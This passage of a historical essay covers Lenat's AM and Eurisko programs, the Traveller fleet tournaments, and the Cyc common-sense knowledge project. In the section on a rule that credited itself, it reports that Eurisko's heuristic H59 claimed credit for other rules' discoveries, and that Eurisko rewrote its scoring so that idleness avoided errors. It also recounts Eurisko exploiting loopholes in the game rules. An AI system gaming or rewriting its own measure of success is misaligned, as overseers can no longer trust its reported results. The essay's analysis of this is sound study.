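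Lenat estimated that AM discovered 25 very good concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 bad ones. The most original concept was numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. Lenat worked out a theory of them by hand, then learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915.

Lenat wrote that all the discoveries in the thesis came from totally unguided runs. However, his task-by-task record of the best run shows that the user supplied algorithms for finding square roots, reversing multiplication and finding divisors. The last two were steps toward the discovery of prime numbers. AM had already found many examples in each case by slower methods, so the user's help probably sped up the discovery more than it caused it.

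### What did the work in AM

Lenat's experiments show that AM's results depended heavily on some of its starting concepts but little on finely tuned scores. When he gave every concept the same starting worth, AM made much the same discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long. When he added basic concepts of plane geometry but no new heuristics, it arrived at congruent and similar triangles. When he removed the concept of equality, it never found numbers. Lenat could not easily measure what each heuristic contributed, because many were "interwoven with each other into large program pieces".

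In 1984 the computer scientists Ritchie and Hanna questioned whether the published heuristics explained AM's success, as Liu recounts in *Cyc*, an essay on Lenat's career. They argued that the thesis documented the program badly and that its control procedure was probably more complicated than taking the top task from a list. The English versions of some heuristics also left out essential details. Liu's example is a rule under which a certain kind of conjecture is interesting if it is "frequently used", with no definition of "frequently". Lenat had not published the code, so other researchers could not see how the program implemented such phrases. The code might have included clever methods specific to number theory, in which case AM's success would be weak evidence for the power of general heuristics.

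Lenat replied the same year in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, written with John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox. Lenat and Brown attributed many of the complaints to misreading. They blamed the real inconsistencies on Lenat's daily changes to the program while he wrote the thesis, and they accepted that he should have provided the code. They said that the code behind phrases such as "not very often" was quite trivial. But they also admitted that, until they wrote the reply, they had not noticed how much knowledge about exploring elementary mathematics these simple definitions contained, which conceded much of what Ritchie and Hanna suspected.

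Lenat and Brown's deeper explanation was also that AM benefited from the programming language Lisp. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short Lisp program and created new concepts by altering these programs. For example, the definition of a set of sets tests whether something is a set and whether each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so many mathematical ideas can be written in it as very short programs, and a small change to one of these programs often produces another mathematical idea.

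*EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on his next program, had already concluded that AM was really exploring short Lisp programs, and that AM's success therefore looked "much more like a fluke". Lenat also attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because AM had started with the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to addition and multiplication.

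AM is therefore weaker evidence for general powers of discovery than its list of results suggests. A program with those starting concepts and that language had a fair chance of reaching prime numbers even if its heuristics would have been useless elsewhere. The geometry experiment counts somewhat against this explanation, but it was small and close to AM's original subject. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody did the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

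### Heuristics that alter heuristics

AM was poor at producing new heuristics, so in Eurisko Lenat made each heuristic a concept that other heuristics could examine and change. The first results were terrible because the IF and THEN parts of a heuristic could each be more than a page of Lisp, and almost any change to such a long program made it useless.

Over about six years, Lenat and his colleagues divided these programs into many small parts with specific purposes. One part might test whether enough time was available, and another might contain only the code to print a message. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, small changes began to produce good heuristics again. Eurisko also defined new types of part, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

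Every concept and heuristic had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with its results. Eurisko also recorded which heuristic had created each new heuristic. According to Liu, when a heuristic gained worth, its creator gained too. A heuristic could therefore have a high worth because it produced good heuristics, even if it was not directly useful.

Lenat gives an example of this process correcting a mistake. One heuristic was to generalise anything that had often been used successfully. Eurisko applied this to a heuristic called H12 and replaced the AND between its conditions with OR. The new version passed its preliminary test of relevance much more often but was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the change. One of these, which survived further testing, was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's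 conditions.

Lenat tried Eurisko on several subjects. In chip design it found a compact three-dimensional component that carried out two logical operations at once. In mathematics it ran for about 500 hours and produced 11 heuristics that Lenat considered valuable, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. It could also rewrite the code that controlled it, but every attempt introduced bugs.

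### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's most famous results came from Traveller, a science-fiction game. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player designed a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules were more than 100 pages long, and each ship had about 50 adjustable features, far too many for anyone to try every combination. Most battles required little tactical skill, so the better design usually won. Nobody connected with Eurisko had played the game before the 1981 tournament.

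Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the weapons, the types of damage and the rules. He also supplied a conventional fleet of 20 large ships as a starting point. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that about 20 huge ships was the best choice.

Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions and compared the winner with the loser. It then wrote several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winning design, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule fit those battles, it built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others. The first changes were random, but the rules that passed these tests guided later changes towards more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. The most general rule it found was that the best value for a feature was usually just short of the most extreme one allowed.

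The work took 1,300 hours of computing. Lenat let Eurisko run overnight and went through the results each morning, deleting heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the victory "about 60/40%" in his own favour, but thought that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognised the importance of some that it undervalued and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

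The final fleet had 96 ships, against about 20 in most other fleets. Of the 96, 75 were slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. Most opponents relied on one enormous gun per ship, which could destroy a ship with a single shot but left them with few targets to lose. Lenat described how the most common kind of battle went:

| Stage of the battle | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
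| Start | 96 | 20 |
| After the first exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| After the second | 70 | 11 |
| After the fourth | 46 | 1 |
| After the fifth | not given | 0 |

Other features of the fleet exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

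Eurisko found another oddity by accident, when one side in a simulated battle lost everything except a tiny lifeboat that the enemy could not hit. It then included a small, very agile ship in its fleet, and ships that could destroy one like it. Lenat's paper describes only one such agile ship, but the fleet list that Liu reproduces from a Traveller magazine has seven.

The tournament had six knockout rounds. Eurisko's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot, and later opponents resigned after one or two rounds of combat. The other finalist also had heavily armoured ships with few large weapons and low agility, but he had nothing like Eurisko's unhittable ship. He surrendered after Lenat explained that if Eurisko began to lose, it could leave only that ship in the front line, withdraw and repair the rest, and in effect restart the battle, as many times as it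 needed to win.

At least one other entrant, the finalist Eurisko beat, had also abandoned the conventional design for something similar, though less extreme. Eurisko's decisive advantage over him was one type of ship and a loophole in the rules on repairs. This complicates popular accounts, which tend to present the victory as a machine finding something that people could not. How much it matters that the fleet surprised its makers is a separate question.

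The organisers changed the rules for 1982, including a ban on repairs during battle. Many of Eurisko's old designs became illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still applied. Most of the ships in its new fleet were very fast and had no armour. Eurisko won again, and its opponent in the final resigned without firing. The second win is better evidence than the first that Eurisko had learned something reusable, because most of its heuristics still worked after the game changed. But less is recorded about it, and Liu found no information on the full composition of the 1982 fleet.

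Lenat said that Eurisko had found loopholes and unforeseen interactions between rules, but he did not claim that it had learned much about real naval warfare. He said its lack of common sense had helped, since most players were applying ideas that work in real life. The game also suited Eurisko because a simulation could test any idea in 2 to 30 minutes, which is not possible for most practical problems.

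### The rule that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not at first see why. They eventually found that whenever Eurisko produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it received credit for work that other heuristics had done.

This was hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics could change any of its code, including any safeguard. Lenat finally moved a small part of the program into code that the rest could not modify.

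Other faults had a similar cause. Lenat later recalled, in a passage quoted by Liu, that he sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Eurisko had shut itself down. It had changed its scoring rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid all errors by doing nothing. Lenat had to add another rule that Eurisko could not change.

These failures arose because Eurisko kept whatever scored well, and changing the score was easier than making discoveries. They required no intention to cheat. Eurisko could alter its own standard of success, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on benchmarks outside the agents it modifies. Any system that improves itself by results needs a measure of success that it cannot rewrite. A person also had to notice each of Eurisko's failures, so its self-improvement was never fully automatic.

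### Why both programs ran out of new results

AM's results became worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. Lenat explained in his thesis that heuristics are often "merely compiled hindsight". Rules drawn from experience with sets gave little help with the new concepts in number theory, and AM could not write better ones. Its definitions also grew from a couple of lines to half a page, so small changes to them seldom made sense. At one stage it repeatedly combined the operation "compose" with itself, producing longer and more useless operations.

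AM also ran out of memory. Lenat put the limits of a run at about 100,000 units of memory and a couple of hours of computing. But he reported that AM's performance usually began to decline before a run ended, so memory was probably not the whole explanation.

Eurisko could write new heuristics, but only by using other heuristics, the first of which people had supplied. According to Liu, the heuristics used to write new ones also stopped yielding much after about a dozen uses. Adding another layer of rules about rules would only have postponed the problem. In 1983 Lenat still thought Eurisko could avoid getting stuck if it kept inventing new kinds of parts for its heuristics, which would keep useful ideas short enough to find by making small changes.

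Lenat soon concluded instead that people keep finding new ideas because they can draw analogies from a vast store of everyday knowledge. He therefore began the Cyc project to supply that knowledge by hand.

The evidence from AM and Eurisko does not establish that a lack of common sense was what limited them. They may have been limited by having no source of new facts. Lenat pointed out that a program that experiments in a simulated Newtonian world might discover Newton's laws but could never discover Einstein's. Or the main obstacle may have been finding a language in which small changes are useful, as his analysis of Lisp suggests. More everyday knowledge would not necessarily have solved either problem.

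Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. This is evidence against the idea that a modest set of rules can extend itself without limit. It is much weaker evidence about larger systems, because a small program on a 1970s computer would probably have stalled whether or not the general approach was severely limited.

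### The recovered source code

For decades other researchers could not check Lenat's accounts against the programs, and he said he had kept no copies. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame searched for file names from Lenat's thesis. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the files in a public archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, which had kept them behind a password during Lenat's lifetime. The files include AM, Eurisko and material related to Traveller. Stanford's library also holds a December 1975 printout of AM's code, *AM coding in Interlisp* (Lenat, 1975).

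Another programmer then ran Eurisko "with almost no changes" in a modern version of Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp that Lenat used, so a working program survives. White_Flame reports no attempt to reproduce the tournament fleets or AM's discoveries, so the reruns so far are not evidence for or against Lenat's account of the results.

Eurisko's victories would be hard to reproduce. Lenat did the tournament work on a Xerox computer, and the version of Eurisko in the Stanford archive may not be the one that won. A rerun would also lack the decisions Lenat made each morning, which were a large part of why he gave himself 60% of the credit for the wins.

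AM is a better candidate, because Lenat's thesis contains long records of its runs to compare with new ones. The code could show what phrases such as "frequently used" meant in practice and whether the control procedure was as simple as Lenat said. Running AM with far more memory would also show how much further it could get with its original heuristics.

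## Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas and moved it to a new company, Cycorp, in 1995. The name comes from "encyclopedia", but the knowledge base mostly contains what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows it. Cyc is the longest and most expensive test of whether people can make a machine intelligent by writing down what it needs to know.

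### The theory of knowledge thresholds

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) set out the theory behind the project, and a longer version followed in 1991. Edward Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules of thumb to a narrow task. He and Lenat argued that a program does a difficult task well mainly because of what it knows about that task, and that its general reasoning methods matter much less.

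Their main example was Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For one molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and a nitrogen atom, each new source of knowledge reduced the number of structures that Dendral had to consider:

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
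| Rules of thumb about mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

The last step used another kind of measurement as well as rules for interpreting it, so its result was not due to the rules alone. But the example shows how knowledge can replace searching. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, after which each extra rule helped less.

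Expert systems failed badly outside their specialities. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in a car with reddish rust spots. People in unfamiliar situations fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with something they know. An engineer facing a strange circuit fault can think about how water leaks from pipes, or just turn the device off and on again. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a broadly intelligent program would need this general knowledge too.

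Lenat and Feigenbaum expected such knowledge to make learning faster, because people learn new things by relating them to what they already know. They therefore proposed three stages. People would first write a large knowledge base by hand. Once the program knew enough to understand ordinary text, it would learn faster by reading. When it had learned what humanity knows, it would have to run experiments to discover more. Only this last stage would take the system past human knowledge, and they said nobody could tell whether discovery would then speed up or slow down.

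Lenat and Feigenbaum thought about a million entries would cover what a person knows. One estimate came from multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each. For another, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky assumed that people form four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that counting the brain's connections gives much larger numbers, but they thought it was unclear how those connections store memories.

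The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith published a long reply in 1991, *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. He objected that Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to engineering details, without a theory of what it is for a system to know or mean something. The sentences in an encyclopedia have meaning because people read them and connect them with the world. Smith thought Cyc's sentences would depend on people in the same way, whereas a person's knowledge is closely tied to acting in the world.

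Cyc could still give correct answers even if this objection holds, and a correct diagnosis is useful no matter who supplies its meaning. The objection is more serious for the proposed third stage, because a system that does its own experiments has to connect its terms with measurements and actions, and adding more sentences does not make that connection.

### How Cyc represents and uses knowledge

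People write Cyc's assertions in a formal language called CycL. Liu gives examples like these, in which `#$` marks a term in Cyc's vocabulary and `?X` is a variable that can stand for anything:

- `(#$isa #$Socrates #$MaleHuman)`: Socrates is a male human.
- `(#$genls #$Dog #$Mammal)`: all dogs are mammals.
- `(#$implies (#$isa ?X #$CanadianProvince) (#$geopoliticalSubdivision #$Canada ?X))`: every Canadian province is a political subdivision of Canada.

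Most of Cyc's knowledge is more like common sense than like facts from a reference book. Lenat (1995), in *A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure*, gave the example that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Cyc's staff found such assertions by reading ordinary text and asking what the writer had assumed. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns do not. The staff then looked for the most general version that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads". They also avoided writing roughly 100 million separate rules, such as "no moose is a mouse", by adding one rule that, by default, two groups in the biological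 classification of species have no members in common unless one group contains the other.

Lenat wrote the 2023 paper with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of neural networks. They explain Cyc's reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. To work out whether the person is smiling, Cyc can use six rules:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
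- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

The inference engine assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. It uses the first two rules to derive that the person loves their daughter, and the next two to derive that the person knows she has accomplished something significant. The remaining rules then imply that the person is happy and therefore smiling, which contradicts the assumption. The engine concludes that the person is smiling, and it can show these steps as its explanation.

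The logic is valid, but the rules are only usually true, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. Errors can build up in longer arguments. If an argument depended on 100 independent rules and each held 99% of the time, all 100 would hold only about 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps, though some of those steps may be certain.

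Cyc treats almost all its rules as defaults that can have exceptions. When arguments conflict, it usually follows the more specific one. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of one town speak Basque. For a Spaniard who lives in that town, Cyc follows the argument that he speaks Basque. Lenat's team at first gave every assertion a numerical degree of certainty, but dozens of people were making up numbers that they could not compare reliably. The team replaced most of these numbers with statements that one assertion is more likely than another.

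Every assertion also belongs to at least one context, which Cyc's makers call a microtheory. Cyc can name several Jedi in a context about *Star Wars*, but in the real-world context it answers that there are none. Assertions in different contexts can therefore contradict each other without making everything provable. Contexts also store shared assumptions, so assertions in the context for 2023 don't each have to specify the year. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts and can create temporary ones by combining them.

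More than 1,100 specialised reasoners work on these assertions. One handles relations such as location. To answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general program would have to follow a long chain from city to state to country and so on. The specialised reasoner stores all the consequences of such chains in advance and looks up the answer in one step. Other reasoners solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. According to Liu, the reasoners cooperate through a shared workspace called a blackboard. When one makes progress, it posts its result there, and the others try to build on it until they solve the problem or run out of time.

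### The switched-off theorem prover

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat seemed at first to think the main problem was how to search for correct inferences. That search becomes harder as the logical language becomes more expressive. Designers cannot combine a language that can state whatever people say, an engine that can derive everything that follows, and answers within a useful time.

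The simplest logics treat a statement such as "it is raining" as a single unit. A program can always work out whether a conclusion follows from such statements, although it may take exponentially long. First-order logic adds variables, which can distinguish "every Swede has a king", where all Swedes share the same king, from "every Swede has a mother", where they don't all share the same mother. A program can eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows in first-order logic, but if the conclusion does not follow, the search may never end.

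Higher-order logic can also make general statements about properties and relations. Under the standard interpretation of this logic, no program can prove everything that follows from a set of higher-order statements, a result closely related to Gödel's theorem. CycL includes higher-order statements and can express beliefs about other people's beliefs. Lenat wanted to keep this expressiveness, so his team accepted that Cyc would miss some valid conclusions and tried to make its reasoning fast.

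Cyc's developers originally kept a general theorem prover as a last resort, for questions that none of the specialised reasoners could make progress on. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat wrote that more than a million queries in a row had reached this prover and timed out, and that this had been happening for decades. His team "quietly turned the general theorem prover off" about ten years before the footnote was written. The only effect he noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran faster.

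At Cyc's scale, the general engine contributed nothing measurable. This is strong evidence against the simple view of symbolic AI in which a single general engine becomes intelligent when people give it enough facts. It is weaker evidence against explicit logic itself, because Cyc's specialised reasoners still derived useful conclusions by following stated rules.

However, people had to write those reasoners. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, Lenat's team showed its chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The team often turned the answer into another reasoner. Lenat and Feigenbaum had claimed that intelligence requires no sophisticated new control methods, because strategies for reasoning are also knowledge. Cyc's reasoners fit that claim if they count as knowledge, but the team needed them because a few general strategies were not powerful enough,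 even with more facts.

### The frame problem

Reasoning about change creates a further difficulty, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. Suppose a robot moves a cup from the kitchen to a desk. A rule can state that the cup is now on the desk, but this rule does not imply that the cup is still blue or that the kitchen door is still open. One could write a separate rule for each property that each action leaves unchanged, but with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that could take nearly 100,000 rules.

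The obvious solution is to assume by default that things stay the same unless there is a reason for them to change. In the 1980s Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that this can go wrong. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. We expect the gun to stay loaded and the man to die. But the default also permits a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. Each story contains one exception to the default, the death in the first and the unloading in the second, so a program that minimises exceptions cannot rule out the second story.

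Raymond Reiter published a better solution in 1991, with one rule for each property. Under this rule, the property is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false. Waiting is not listed as an action that unloads a gun, so the gun stays loaded. A thousand properties need about a thousand rules. The designer must list everything that can change each property, which is practical for a warehouse robot but much harder for everyday life. Lenat and Marcus describe a looser method for everyday facts. For example, someone who owns a house today probably owned it two years ago, but the probability falls over longer periods and with events such as a divorce.

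Philosophers also use "frame problem" for the broader question of how a system can find the few beliefs that matter to a new situation without checking all of them. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen is an example. Reiter's rules do not solve this problem, because they describe what an action changes, not which facts are worth considering. Cyc's contexts and specialised reasoners help, but people designed most of them for situations they had foreseen. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) still lists ignoring irrelevant details as an open challenge for automated reasoning.

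### Knowledge that people cannot state

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the project rested on a mistake about human skill. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later books, he argued that common sense consists largely of know-how, which people acquire through practice and cannot put into words. A learner might change gear by following a rule about speed, but an experienced driver responds to the sound and feel of the engine without consulting any rule. Dreyfus gave the example of how far to stand from someone in a conversation. People adjust the distance according to the person, the place and the mood, but nobody taught them rules for this, and they could not write them down. If much of common sense is like this, interviewing people cannot get it into a knowledge base.

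Lenat and Feigenbaum had a partial answer from their experience with expert systems. Experts could not recite all their rules at the start, but they could recognise a program's mistakes and explain how to correct them. Most of the rules came from these corrections. People may therefore be able to state much more of what they know when they are considering a particular case.

They had another answer for perception and movement. Cyc only had to describe riding a bicycle in enough detail to understand people who do it, for example that a rider who stops pedalling will slow down. It did not have to be able to ride one itself. This is a reasonable reply for a system that answers questions, but it is less convincing for tasks such as judging whether a patient looks ill, where people want the machine to have the skill itself.

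Neural networks have since learned to recognise objects and hold conversations from examples, without anyone stating the rules. Their success supports Dreyfus's view that writing rules was a poor way to capture such skills. It also counts against the idea that a machine needs a human body and upbringing to acquire them. His argument is most damaging to symbolic AI that relies on hand-written rules, because a program that learns its own rules does not depend on what people can put into words. Such a program may, however, need so many rules that nobody can follow them.

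### What Cyc cost and what it did

Liu puts Cyc's totals at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. The labour was about ten times what Lenat and Feigenbaum had predicted. Cycorp found that larger teams usually produced less in total.

Liu also estimates that the cost of a new assertion fell from about $5 between 1990 and 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. These estimates must be rough, because the overall average of nearly $7 is higher than either. The fall could mean that existing knowledge was making it easier to add more, as the theory predicted. But Cycorp was doing more commercial work by then, and a company's written procedures are easier to formalise than common sense about everyday objects such as tables. Liu points out that costs also fall with experience in most industries.

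Cyc's paying customers included government agencies, drug companies and banks, but Liu found detailed reports of only two applications. One was a database on terrorism that ran from 2004 to 2008 and held more than 200,000 assertions about people, groups and attacks. The other helped researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, find patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" as a typical request. A pericardial window is a heart operation.

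The hospital project is the best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was useful. According to Liu, Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer questions were already in the knowledge base. However, this is Lenat's own figure, and it does not show how well an ordinary medical database would have done without the rest of Cyc. Liu also quotes anonymous former employees who thought that much of the success of Cyc's commercial projects came from algorithms their colleagues had written for each customer.

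Lenat and Marcus describe another project with the clinic that was closer to scientific discovery. Statistical analysis had found many links between genetic mutations and diseases, most of them probably accidental. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain led from a mutation through a protein and a chemical reaction to weakened bones, and also predicted slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in patients' records. This is a promising use of explicit reasoning, but Lenat and Marcus do not say how many of the explanations were right.

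Cyc never reached the stage of learning mainly by reading. It could turn CycL into stiff but understandable English, because that only required templates. Turning English into CycL was much harder. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. Cyc was supposed to have the common sense needed to tell the difference. According to Liu, human reviewers of a 2006 system that turned facts found on the web into CycL judged only about half of its sentences correct. In 2023 Cyc's staff were still checking every new assertion by hand.

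By 2017 Cyc had about 1.5 million terms, more than the million entries that Lenat and Feigenbaum had thought would cover what people know. Their theory implied that reading should have become Cyc's main source of new knowledge by then. It had not, which is substantial evidence against the theory. Defenders could argue that early design choices held the project back. They could also argue that the threshold is higher, but the theory makes no prediction if they can raise the threshold after each failure. Cyc's failure is weaker evidence about symbolic systems in general, because it comes from one team using one language.

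### The missing tests

Outsiders could not easily check how well Cyc reasoned, because Cycorp published no results on standard tests. In a 2015 article that Liu quotes, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Some organisations had evaluated it privately. Davis and Marcus found few published examples of its common-sense reasoning and could not tell how much of the knowledge base dealt with common sense. Both favour symbolic methods, so their complaint does not stem from hostility to the approach.

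Davis later suggested that Cycorp choose a task on which Cyc did well and demonstrate it. The Winograd schemas would have been a natural choice. They are well-known puzzles much like the sentence about the police and the demonstrators, and Lenat regarded them as a good test of real understanding. Liu found no published score for Cyc on them.

Secrecy probably also limited the project's influence. Cycorp released a small part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc but withdrew it in 2017. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside the company lukewarm and suggests its closed nature as a possible reason.

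The lack of published results should lower our estimate of Cyc's abilities somewhat, since Cycorp would have had good commercial reasons to publish an excellent score. But the company kept most things private, including some that might have impressed people, so the lack of results is weaker evidence than a bad score would have been.

### Can learned knowledge stay readable?

The obvious alternative to writing everything by hand is to let the machine learn. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described a dilemma in a comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an online essay about whether an elegant algorithm for intelligence would stay understandable. He asked whether the source code of an intelligent machine would contain facts such as "tires are usually black". If it does, people have to write an enormous and complicated program, because the world is complicated. If it does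 not, the code must be a learning algorithm that learns such facts for itself. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so is the one that trains a neural network, and nobody can read the network that results.

The essay reaches a similar conclusion from mathematics. It cites Legg's theorem that very general predictors must be complex, and notes that perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. A system that learned to store its knowledge as compactly as possible would therefore become unreadable, even if its original code was simple. But a designer could accept a larger and slower system to keep it readable, so this does not prove that every intelligent system must be unreadable.

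Cyc suggests that people can check a system's answers even when the system is too large for anyone to read and keep in mind. It contains 30 million assertions, but a person who doubts an answer needs to read only the ones that led to it. A neural network's answers usually can't be checked this way, because even if someone could trace which numbers produced an answer, the individual numbers would mean nothing to a reader.

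It is harder to know what learned symbols mean. Cyc's terms are readable because people chose them and gave them names such as `#$Dog`. A learning program can build readable rules from those terms. But to learn things that people do not already know, it will probably need new concepts, and these will not come with helpful names. AM's user could call a new concept "Primes" because he already knew about prime numbers. A million useful concepts that nobody recognises would be very hard to understand, even though they were explicit in form.

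Byrnes's dilemma is therefore a serious objection to the hope that a superhuman system would be easy to inspect, but not to the possibility of a superhuman symbolic system, since rules can work even if people don't understand them.

### Joining Cyc to language models

Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. The models would supply the breadth and fluency that Cyc lacked, and Cyc would provide explanations and check the models' statements. Cyc could also generate billions of common-sense statements for training future models, including facts people seldom write down, such as the fact that everyone believes cats can breathe.

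The most important part of the plan for Cyc itself was a new way to learn from text. Cyc's staff had asked the language model GPT-3 to translate an English question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL. The answer looked almost right, but it had the date touching the object and left out the person being asked. Lenat and Marcus thought Cyc might be able to repair such drafts more easily than it could translate English on its own. Cyc would then check whether it could already prove or disprove each new statement.

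They also suggested a way to train the model to translate better. Cyc would turn its existing assertions into English, the model would translate the English back, and the original assertions would serve as the correct answers. This could produce millions of examples without anyone labeling them by hand. But the examples would all be in Cyc's own simple English, so a model that did well on them might still struggle with metaphor or sarcasm.

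The plan partly departs from the original theory. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected a program to need a large store of hand-written knowledge before it could read well. Language models learned to handle English without one, and Lenat hoped to use them for the task at which Cyc had failed.

Lenat died a month after finishing the paper. *Building Trustworthy AI* adds two abilities to the 16 that he and Marcus listed as ones a trustworthy AI should have. It describes Cyc as too complex and too closed to build on, and looks elsewhere for the reasoning part.

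Chaudhri and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Cyc, propose a new public knowledge resource in a paper that came out of a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers. Many groups would write separate modules of knowledge, which engineers could install as easily as they now install a software library. Each piece of knowledge would come with its source and the context in which it applies. Contributors would not have to agree on a single language, and could even use unambiguous English. This would avoid Cyc's dependence on one company, but knowledge written for one system is still hard to use in another. Basic theories also lack a good way to distinguish the two meanings of "contains" in "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol".

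They note that researchers have made great progress on many of the jobs Lenat had in mind for Cyc, including translation and speech recognition, much of it through neural networks and simpler databases. They think explicit knowledge is still needed where people must be able to check the answer, as in calculating income tax. They expect a shared resource to make "superhuman knowledge aggregation" possible in fields such as molecular biology, where no one can read all the published research, but their plan does not include a machine that starts to educate itself once it knows enough.

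## Whether a system surprises its makers

Lenat and Feigenbaum hoped that Cyc would eventually discover things nobody had told it. One proposed sign of this ability is a result the program's makers did not expect. Surprise is weak evidence of intelligence on its own, because faults, long calculations and the makers' own ignorance also cause it. It is stronger evidence when people write down their predictions beforehand and then compare how well different explanations of the program predicted the result.

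### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against "exaggerated ideas" of its powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow a piece of mathematics but not anticipate new truths.

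The longer quotation in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* includes Lovelace's less familiar view that the machine would influence science indirectly. She thought people who rearranged their formulas to suit it would see their subjects in a new light, so people would still make the discoveries.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agreed that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could originate anything, but pointed out that this did not make such a machine impossible. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any digital machine that could originate something.

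Turing then considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He answered that machines surprised him "with great frequency", often because he had hurriedly worked out what to expect and made a wrong assumption. He expected critics to reply that the machine deserved no credit for such surprises.

His better argument was that people who know some facts do not automatically know everything that follows from them. For example, the rules of arithmetic determine the prime factors of every 300-digit number, but someone who knows those rules may be unable to find the factors. This matters for explicit logic because a knowledge base already implies everything an inference engine can validly derive from it. If working out consequences were trivial, the makers of a logical system could never learn anything new from it.

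Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, quotes a 1951 radio broadcast by Turing. He was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if its program led it to do something interesting that people had not anticipated. He gave no test of what was interesting.

### Surprise as a requirement for experiments

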